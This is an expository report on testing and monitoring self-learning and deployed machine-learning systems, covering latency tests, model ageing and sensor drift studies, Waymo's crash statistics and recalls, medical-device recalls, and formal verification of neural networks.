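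Testers who examine only a model's answers can easily miss timing problems. In *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, Swami (2026) ran an image classifier on a small computer, once on its graphics processor and once on its main processor. The device had to produce an answer every 100 milliseconds. Swami then added other work a connected device might do, including wireless connections, disk access and heavy use of the processor and memory.

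Across 107,500 classifications, the outputs barely changed, so both versions would have passed an accuracy test. On the graphics processor, 99% of answers arrived within about 11 milliseconds under every load. On the main processor, the average time rose from 14.5 milliseconds when idle to 104 milliseconds under the combined load, and the slowest 1% took at least 165 milliseconds. The article's graph indicates that about a quarter of the answers missed the deadline, although the article emphasises the slowest 1%.

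One researcher ran this test on one board, and the two versions also differed in software and numerical precision. Swami attributes most of the difference to competition for shared memory and processing time, but the experiment cannot fully separate these causes. It still shows that a model can keep giving the right answers while the device becomes too slow to use them. A tenth of a second could matter to a monitor that has to stop a damaged fan, though not to a heating controller that acts every few minutes. Training the model while the device is running would add another load, so testers should measure response times during training as well.

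### Searches that find no failure

One confirmed violation proves that a system can fail, but a search that finds none may have missed one. This happened with the steam condenser in the competition. In 2025, a tool called FReaK found a violation in all ten of its runs against the condenser's neural controller, after an average of 45 simulations. In 2026, FReaK did not take part, and no tool that tried to break the controller succeeded. The tools could choose how to vary the steam flow over time, so FReaK may have done better partly because it tried different kinds of input.

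Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, criticise search-based testing because it can't formally guarantee how much it has covered. They propose using simulations to learn a simplified model of the system, then generating tests that cover that model's states. In early trials, they used a language model to turn the Texas driving handbook into test scenarios. These exposed failures in three driving systems, one of which ignored a stop sign. Their full method would make coverage measurable, but only for the simplified model, which would lack any behaviour of the real system that the simulations never revealed.

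Other researchers attach a probability to a test result that shows no violations. Part-X, one of the methods in the competition report, fits a statistical model to the scores and estimates what share of the input space contains violations. One problem involved a line of five cars in which the gap between the last two had to reopen regularly. Part-X found no violations, and the results list the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval as zero. Two other tools each found confirmed violations in eight of ten runs. On a related problem, Part-X found violations in at least nine of its ten runs and still reported an upper limit of zero. The share of inputs that cause violations may have been too small for the model to detect, but it can still matter if those inputs are common in operation.

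Liu and colleagues calculate confidence differently in a second test, which resembles a driving exam. They assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and place tests closer together where danger is greater. In their example of a vehicle cutting in, they set the probability of a hidden failure near each passed case to zero. The calculated confidence therefore depends on the same smoothness assumption that makes learned models hard to test, and passing the cases does not check that assumption. Wotawa notes that testers still need a way to decide when to stop if no test fails.

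This question recurs every night for the self-learning heating controller. Testing each of the 100,000 new models with 1,500 simulations takes 150 million simulations. If each lasts one second, the company needs about 14,000 processors to finish between retraining at three in the morning and first use at six. A large company could afford that, and a confirmed violation would be a good reason to keep the previous night's model in that home. But if the search found no violation in a model, the company would know only that the model had passed 1,500 simulated runs. To claim more, it would need evidence that those runs covered the dangerous conditions, or a justified estimate of how likely the search was to miss a failure.

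## Measurements of how model quality changes over months and years

How often a company needs to repeat its tests depends on how quickly its models get worse in use. To measure this, researchers usually train a model on data from one period, leave it unchanged, and score it on data from later periods.

### Two years of traffic from 21 device types

Internet providers want to know which devices their customers have connected, so they can warn the owners of vulnerable ones. A model can often identify a device from the size and timing of its messages. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) measured how long such a model stays accurate. The model does not affect what the devices do, but its inputs drift because firmware updates and other changes alter the devices' traffic.

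The researchers recorded connections from 21 types of device in a laboratory, including smart speakers, cameras, plugs and a bathroom scale. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 70% of the connections from October to December 2021. On the other 30%, it achieved a macro F1 score of 0.974 out of 1. Macro F1 reflects both how many of a device's connections the model finds and how often its identifications are right, averaged over the device types. Because the test connections came from the same three months as the training data, the score did not measure how long the accuracy would last.

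The researchers then ran the unchanged model on 3.38 million connections from 2022 and 2023 and scored it every week. The score began to decline around the middle of 2022 and partly recovered in the second half of 2023. This score was an average, and results differed widely between device types. The model kept recognising six types well, got worse at eleven, and got worse and then better at four.

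One smart-home hub was easy to recognise for almost 14 months, hard for the next five, and then easy again. It became easy again because its new traffic pattern happened to be one the model could still classify correctly, not because the traffic had returned to its original pattern. A tester who checked the model only in January and December 2023 would have missed the failure.

Retraining the model every week on all the new traffic almost eliminated the decline, but it required about 33,000 connections a week, each labelled with the correct device. The laboratory already knew which device had made each connection, but an internet provider would have to identify the devices itself. The study covers only one laboratory and one type of model, so the timing of the decline may differ elsewhere.

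### Ageing models in four industries

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, had earlier looked for the same effect across industries. They used 32 datasets: waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 airports, 11 share prices, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They paired each dataset with four common types of model, trained each model on a year of data, and tested it on data from a later date. They ran 20,000 such trials with randomly chosen dates and measured ageing as

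$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta t)=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0+\Delta t)}{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $t_0$ is the date of training and $\Delta t$ is the model's age. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

Models degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations, in several ways. In some cases, errors rose slowly. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year before its errors climbed steeply, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error barely changed, but the gap between good and bad predictions widened. Errors in some airport and clinic models followed a yearly cycle, even though the original data showed no seasonal pattern.

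The 91% figure does not measure how serious the degradation was. Eleven of the datasets were share prices, which often move outside their range in the training year. Models built from decision trees cannot predict values beyond that range, which could explain some of the failures.

Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, partly because they chose datasets without abrupt changes. That conclusion is too strong for a model whose parameters stay fixed. If $h$ is the model and $\ell$ measures the size of an error, the expected error at time $t$ is

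$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_t}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

If the model $h$ is fixed, its quality can change only if $p_t$, the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs, changes. Gradual changes, or changes in the relation between inputs and outputs, can occur without a sudden shift in the data. The results better support the narrower claim that the amount of visible drift is a poor guide to how much a particular model's quality will fall. The traffic study is consistent with this, since the hub's traffic changed twice but only one of the changes made the model perform worse.

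### Three years of gas-sensor readings

Drift can also come from the sensor itself. A metal-oxide gas sensor changes its electrical resistance when gas reaches its surface, and ageing and contamination alter this response. In *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (2015), Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta describe a three-year record of 16 such sensors exposed to six gases under controlled conditions. The record contains 13,910 measurements in ten batches.

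Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, trained a small neural network on the first batch, which covers two months. The network correctly identified the gas in 92.6% of unseen measurements from that batch, but its accuracy averaged 38.7% on the nine later batches. Random guessing among six equally common gases would be right about 17% of the time. Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, trained several common types of model on the first ten months of data and tested them on the remaining 26. Accuracy fell sharply for every type as the data moved further from the training period.

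Sensor ageing is only one possible reason for these falls. *Using context to adapt to sensor drift* (2020) notes that the experimenters exposed the sensors to interfering chemicals between batches. The mix of gases also changed. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) lists 20 measurements for month 8, all of the same gas, and 600 of each gas for month 36. The record has no measurements from months 5 to 7, 25 to 29 or 31 to 35. A month-by-month accuracy curve would therefore have long gaps and compare different mixtures of gases.

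Flaws in a dataset can also make a model look better than it is. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) found that the gases in another widely used dataset could be identified accurately from the sensors' baseline signal alone, without their response to the gas. A model could therefore score well without learning to recognise gases.

Ageing may degrade some outputs much more than others. *Temperature‐Modulated MEMS Gas Sensor Array Enabled by Physics‐Informed Deep Learning* describes a detector for gases that overheating batteries release. After 60 days of continuous ageing, the detector scored 94.8% for detecting gas, 53.6% for identifying which gas it was and 30.7% for estimating its concentration. It could still warn that gas was present, but a system that chose its response according to the type of gas would often choose wrongly.

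These figures may not apply to current products. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, point out that most drift datasets are over ten years old and that sensors have since improved. They therefore recorded a year of data from a newer 62-sensor device.

### Noticing a decline without correct answers

The gas researchers knew which gas they had released, but a device in use rarely has that information. It can instead monitor its inputs or the model's confidence, but neither reliably shows whether the model is still accurate.

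Azizi and colleagues built a detector that flagged a connection if any of its 22 measured features was unusual for the device the model had predicted. Over two years, without updates, it caught 77% of the misidentified connections on average but also flagged 51% of the correctly identified ones. This false alarm rate was 29% in the first six months and rose because devices kept changing in ways that did not cause misidentifications.

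Monitoring inputs also misses changes that affect only the correct answer. For example, a medicine could make a previously harmless heart rhythm dangerous without altering the signal a heart monitor receives.

A model's reported confidence can become less reliable over time. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Jourdan and colleagues found that all their gas models were well calibrated on unseen data from the first ten months. On later data, calibration was much worse, and for most of the models it worsened as accuracy fell. Random forests held up best.

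With correct answers, a monitor can measure the error rate directly, but this can take a long time. Suppose a heart monitor's error rate doubles from $p_0=2\%$ to $p_1=4\%$. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of checked readings needed is about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2\approx 390.$$

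If a doctor checks one randomly chosen reading a day, this takes 13 months. Doctors are also more likely to check readings that triggered an alert, so they would find many of the false alarms but few of the missed abnormalities.

The choice of examples to check matters for retraining too. Azizi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which connections to label each week.

| Connections labelled for retraining | Share of all connections | Average weekly score |
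|---|---|---|
| Those the detector flagged | 2.7% | 0.917 |
| Random sample, at the rate the detector flagged connections | 10.2% | 0.965 |
| Random sample | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Those with the lowest model confidence | 0.1% | 0.885 |
| Random sample, larger in weeks with more flagged connections | 0.083% | 0.893 |

Random sampling did better than using the flagged connections, but it used almost four times as many labels. The rates differed because the researchers updated the detector with the connections they labelled, and it flagged fewer over time when it learned only from those it had flagged. The fairer comparison is at 0.1%, where random sampling did slightly better than choosing the connections with the least confident predictions.

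The detector's selections could mislead, as they did for the Google Nest Mini, a smart speaker. Its score fell from 0.938 to 0.446 in the week starting 30 July 2022, and was 0.389 the following week, even after retraining on the flagged connections. Those connections covered much less of the speaker's new behaviour than a random sample did.

A 0.1% sample is only about 33 connections a week, so this kind of maintenance can take little work. But if a dangerous condition appeared in one of every 100,000 connections, a random sample of that size would include it about once every 58 years, so a maker would need to look for such cases separately.

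### Whether learning on the device helps

The gas-sensor results suggest that further learning can help when correct labels are available. Kim and colleagues gave their network labels for a fifth of each later batch, and average accuracy rose from 38.7% to 47.9%. When the network learned from confident predictions instead, accuracy was 37.5%, no better than without adaptation. The improvement with labels is uncertain because the researchers used only five random splits, too few for their statistical test to reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

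Even without further adaptation, models trained on all earlier batches, with their labels, averaged 89.0% on the next batch. These models had more data and more recent data than one trained on the first batch alone, so the result does not separate the two benefits. Kim and colleagues also designed their system to adapt the model on a server and then send it to the device, which would let a manufacturer test it first.

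In *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, Dong, Li and Yajima (2026) report that a simulated network that learns without labels and adjusts itself after every measurement outperformed several older methods on the same three-year record. However, they compared each method only on the gas it identified best, and a safety device would also need to recognise the others.

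Few researchers have tested learning under continuing change in real products. Pavan and colleagues surveyed roughly 70 works. Those that proposed new learning methods mostly used standard image collections, and several simulated drift by corrupting the data. Among the works on specific applications, only those on sensor calibration dealt with continuing change. None of the works on continuing change reported energy use, although a battery-powered device would consume energy with every update.

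In the successful applications, developers planned from the start how to obtain correct answers. Some applications asked users for a few labelled examples or guided them through a set-up routine. Others used a second sensor to supply the answer, or learned what was normal from unlabelled data.

*MetaCLBench* (Li, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured the resources used by learning on small computers with between 512 MB and 4 GB of memory. The models had to learn each new category from up to 30 labelled examples. For the simpler networks, the most efficient method was LifeLearner, which stores compressed examples and replays them during training to reduce forgetting. The table compares LifeLearner with ordinary transfer learning, which adapts a previously trained model, and with a reference model that received all the new categories at once.

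| New sounds to learn | Transfer learning accuracy | LifeLearner accuracy | Reference accuracy | Energy, LifeLearner / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 spoken commands | 21% | 71% | 71% | 0.35 / 2.6 kJ |
| 5 urban sounds | 18% | 65% | 71% | 1.7 / 4.5 kJ |
| 20 environmental sounds | 20% | 38% | 44% | 7.8 / 20.3 kJ |

On a computer with 1 GB of memory, LifeLearner learned the spoken commands in 76 seconds, while the reference model took 570 seconds. Two other methods ran out of memory on the other two tasks because they needed over 2 GB for each. LifeLearner still used 3.4 MB for the spoken commands, but many of the microcontrollers in Pavan and colleagues' survey have half a megabyte or less.

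Learning on a small device is therefore possible, but accuracy varied widely between tasks. The benchmark tests whether a model can add new categories, but not whether it stays accurate as familiar ones change. For example, a smart speaker could learn ten new commands and still get worse at understanding its owner's voice as the microphone ages.

### Recordings do not react to the model

Most of these experiments replay recorded data, so the model's answers do not affect what happens next. The usual test for continuing change also unrealistically lets the model learn from the correct answer immediately after each prediction. A heart monitor that waits three weeks for a cardiologist's report could repeat the same mistake until it arrives.

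A replay can also include data that the device's own actions would have prevented. Suppose a monitor wrongly shuts down a healthy fan because its vibration has changed. The fan in the recording keeps running, and later data show that the new vibration was harmless. In a factory, the shutdown would stop the fan, so the model would never get that data and might make the same mistake after every restart.

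To measure these effects, the heating company could randomly assign homes to a frozen controller or one that retrains every night, and compare the two groups over a winter. This could reveal common problems, such as cold rooms or a burner that switches on and off too often. But if 100 homes ran the learning version for six months without a dangerous failure, they would provide about 438,000 hours of evidence, far short of the 3 million needed to claim less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

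## Records of deployed products, recalls and accidents

Products in ordinary use build up operating time much faster than a trial in 100 homes. Some of the most detailed public records come from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo updates its cars' software through new releases, and it does not blame a model that learned on the road in any of the recall filings described here. These records are therefore evidence about updated products, not self-learning ones.

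### 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The approximate crash counts below follow from the differences Waymo published between its cars and the benchmark.

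| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Benchmark per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 3 | 58 |

With 183 injury crashes, chance could move Waymo's rate by about 15% in either direction, far too little to explain the gap. The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. For injury crashes, it also assumes that 32% of those involving human drivers are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The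 other two comparisons do not correct for unreported human crashes, so any such crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar result with a different method. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read several companies' crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag opened, but as unlikely to be reported if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes would have been reported, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

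Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency in what counts as reportable. It also argued that human drivers are far too low a standard. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person.

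The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two other limits of the IIHS study. Driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, and Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study period, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's airbag figures largely avoid the first problem, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and they also show an 82% reduction. The lack of freeway driving still limits both comparisons.

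### Where the mileage runs out

The record strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary injury crashes than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. The advantage is largest where people often make mistakes. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Deaths are too rare to support a similar conclusion. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show parity with human drivers at 95% confidence. Waymo says it has too few miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

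As further evidence, Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many deaths that human drivers cause. However, the simulations cannot reveal the kinds of fatal crashes that only a machine would cause, because they recreate only crashes that human drivers had.

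The mileage also combines every software release since driverless service began. Waymo explains that dividing it by release would weaken the statistics. If a new release raised the injury crash rate by half and drove 10 million miles, it would have about ten injury crashes, compared with seven at the old rate. A release that changed nothing would have at least ten about one time in seven. The pooled record shows how the fleet has performed over the years, but a dangerous release could be deployed and replaced without visibly changing the average.

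### Conditions that earlier testing missed

Recall filings give more detail about particular faults. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and writes the account itself. A software recall may not require a visit to a garage, and Waymo had sometimes updated every car before it filed.

| Condition | Cars | Events described | Remedy |
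|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates across the road | 1,212 | 16 collisions, December 2022 to December 2024 | New software, in all cars by 26 December 2024 |
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations, September to November 2025 | New software, in all cars by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 3,791 | One car, 20 April 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy still in development in May |
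| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries, April and May 2026 | New software, in all cars by 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries, October and November 2026 | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a final remedy |
| Hand signals from police officers | 4,488 | One collision, May 2026 | New software, finished on 6 November 2026 |

The flood case shows that a system can recognise a danger and still respond badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away in San Antonio. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected the water.

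Two assumptions behind conventional testing probably failed here. Testers had not covered an important input, and test conditions may not have resembled those in San Antonio, which is not among the five areas in Waymo's mileage record. Waymo responded the same day by no longer sending cars to faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This restriction reduces the number of inputs the software has to handle, but it depends on predicting where the floods will be.

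NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for cars entering construction zones. Either the software failed to recognise the zone, or it drove in because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In Phoenix, cars passed signs closing a ramp, and in the San Francisco Bay Area, they drove between cones marking a closed lane. Cones and signs are common, so testing probably missed particular combinations of them with the surrounding traffic.

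One car entered a zone on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May, so all 13 entries happened on three days. Thousands of cars can drive for weeks without a known entry and then have seven in a day. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same obstacle, so their trials are not independent.

Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and another three times on 9 November. Waymo had already narrowed the cars' operating conditions on 6 November to prevent such entries, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November.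 The state's regulator stressed that the new incidents had followed corrective action for the earlier ones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

None of the 11 autumn entries caused a collision or an injury, so they would not add to a count of injury crashes even if Waymo's comparison included freeways. A fleet can therefore have both a low crash rate and a serious untested weakness.

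Tiền Phong reports that the car in the hand-signal collision correctly recognised a police officer's signal to stop and waited at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. A tester who showed the software an officer's signal and an empty junction separately could have seen two correct responses, because the failure occurred only when the signal came first, the officer was then hidden, and the junction looked clear afterwards.

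### A fault that arrived with an update

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a change to one part of a system can invalidate earlier testing of another. The company's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

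The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. Earlier tests had examined it in a system with a different prediction method, so it was wrong to assume that the system in use was the one tested. Waymo presumably tested the new release too, but the fault still reached the road. No collision occurred.

Field monitoring found the problem quickly. The first known event was on 22 September, Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and every affected car had the new software eight weeks after the first event. This is the best argument for relying on field data, because a company that can update its whole fleet can also repair a fault everywhere at once. Waymo was slower to fix the collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists collisions starting in December 2022, and the software that greatly reduced them did not reach the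 whole fleet until two years later.

It is less clear whether the school-bus repair worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported in November 2026 that NHTSA was examining whether the repair was effective, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

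At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

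In this case, the person acting as an oracle gave the wrong answer. A company that used such answers to label training or test data would record the mistake as correct behaviour. Human drivers also made mistakes, as five other vehicles passed the same bus.

### Medical devices and a cold house

Recalls are also common among medical products that contain learned models. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* counted 182 recall events affecting 60 AI-enabled devices, about three per device, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Problems that appear this early probably existed at release, because there was little time for gradual drift. Most likely, the test inputs did not resemble real use, or testers missed some conditions.

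A recall of an AI-enabled device may concern a cable, a battery or ordinary software, so the total number of recalls does not show how often learned models gave wrong outputs. Learning in operation is also an unlikely cause, because the algorithms that the FDA clears have typically been locked. An investigator has to look at the cause of each recall to decide which assumption of testing failed.

In January 2016, some owners of the Nest Learning Thermostat, a product much like the heating controller, found their homes cold because the thermostat's battery had drained. The company told the *New York Times* that a December software update contained a bug that did not appear for about two weeks.

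The thermostat learned its owners' habits, but the company blamed the update. The untested input was elapsed time. A 30-hour trial would miss a fault that takes two weeks to appear, even with 100,000 thermostats. Running more units at once shortens a test only if a unit's chance of failing does not depend on how long it has been running.

### Counts without a denominator

To calculate a failure rate, an assessor needs to know how many opportunities there were to fail. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin. The failure rate would be 1.9% if the cars had met 1,000 stopped buses, but 0.019% if they had met 100,000.

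Raw accident counts can be misleading, especially when a fleet is growing. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. Outsiders cannot calculate this rate for other driverless fleets. IIHS found that US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. Its researchers identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, another robotaxi company, but could not tell whether that was many or few.

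Reporting requirements also change. Until a 2025 amendment, driverless-car companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. People, by contrast, leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge the rest by hand. *Rise of the machines*, the source of the IIHS figures, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

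A recall also requires someone to decide that a pattern of behaviour is a safety defect. Waymo decided to recall its chains-and-gates software four months after it had finished replacing it, so dating the fault by the recall would place it too late.

Crash data also leave out some indirect effects. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car, to match the way police count vehicles. If a robotaxi stops unexpectedly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, that crash does not count against Waymo. The figures for human drivers omit such crashes too, but the comparison is fair only if human drivers cause them about as often as Waymo's cars do.

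Field records would be harder to use for a self-learning product. Waymo could identify the cars affected by the school-bus fault from the dates of two software releases. If one of the 100,000 heating controllers learned to turn the burner off during a frost, the company could not use a release number to identify other homes with the same weakness. It would have to examine each home's current model, and the failed model might have changed by the next night. To investigate, the company would need to save every model before retraining, along with the readings that led to each decision.

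Even complete records come too late to protect the first people a fault affects. The car in the San Antonio flood was empty, but the software would have allowed the same decision with a passenger inside. A fault in the heating controllers that appears only in hard frost could affect every home in a cold region on the same night, before the company received any complaints.

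## Mathematical proof as a substitute for testing

A mathematical proof could rule out such a fault before the company sells any controllers. Each test checks only one sequence of readings, but a proof can cover every sequence in a stated set, even if the set contains $10^{60}$ of them.

Formal verification needs three mathematical descriptions. The system model contains the network's parameters and the code around it. The environment model describes the surroundings, such as how quickly the house loses heat and how large each sensor's error can be. The specification states the rules the system must follow, such as keeping the burner off when its water is hotter than 85 °C. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the environment model allows. It may instead find a counterexample, which is an input that makes the system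 break the specification, or it may run out of time.

### Why proofs split into cases

Many neural networks use a function called relu, which replaces negative values by zero and leaves other values unchanged. Take a tiny network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, with the output

$$y=\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2-x_1).$$

Suppose the specification requires $y$ to stay below 1.5. The quickest method tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each relu lies between 0 and 1, and $y$ is at most 2. That bound is true but too loose to prove the specification. For $y$ to reach 2, $x_1$ would have to be both larger and smaller than $x_2$. The method cannot rule out this impossible case because separate ranges don't record how the two differences are related.

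Splitting the problem into cases restores the lost information. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second relu is zero and $y=x_1-x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_2\ge x_1$, then $y=x_2-x_1$, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1.

Each relu is either passing its input through or blocking it, so a network with $n$ of them has up to $2^n$ cases. For 300 relus, that is about $2\times10^{90}$. Verifiers therefore try to prove as much as possible before splitting. One way is to put a straight line above each relu. When $z$ lies between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{relu}(z)\le(z+1)/2$, and so

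$$y\le\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1.$$

The inputs cancel, which proves the bound without any splitting. But the line is loose in places. When $x_1=x_2$, it allows $y$ to be as high as 1, although $y$ is 0. In a deep network this looseness builds up from layer to layer, so the verifier still has to split some relus.

Neural-network verification is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known method can find one, or rule one out, in a reasonable time for every network, and probably none exists.

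*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems that shows why it is hard to prove properties of neural networks. Each problem starts as a logic puzzle, which asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The designer turned the puzzle into a network with one input per value. The network's outputs can reach certain levels only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and computer scientists have looked for a fast general solver for decades without finding one. Particular cases can still be easy, and four tools in the competition solved all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 true-or-false values each.

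### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. They applied it to 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, and outputs turning advice for the pilot. One of the ten specifications forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

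The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, which ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It uses straight-line bounds like the one above and splits a problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. A deliberately simple tool, which looked for counterexamples and then tried the bounds without splitting, solved 46%. Eleven teams entered, compared with eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

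The winner's results varied widely between tasks.

| What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifies small photographs, using a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
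| Recognises road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies small photographs into 100 types | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifies larger photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. The verifier solved every problem on the largest network but failed on more than a third of those for a transformer with fewer than 80,000 parameters. A transformer is a type of network that multiplies its internal values together, which makes tight bounds harder to compute. The specification also matters. For the largest network, each of the eighteen proofs covered only one photograph and small changes to some or all of its pixels, leaving almost all possible photographs unexamined.

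Of the networks in the table, the aircraft-part networks most resemble an industrial IoT sensor. They read several sensors over a period of time, and their specifications include limits on how much the prediction may change when some readings change by 5% to 40%. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. The road-sign networks use parameters that are mostly +1 or −1, a design that suits devices with little memory or power. No tool proved any of the 45 specifications for the road-sign networks.

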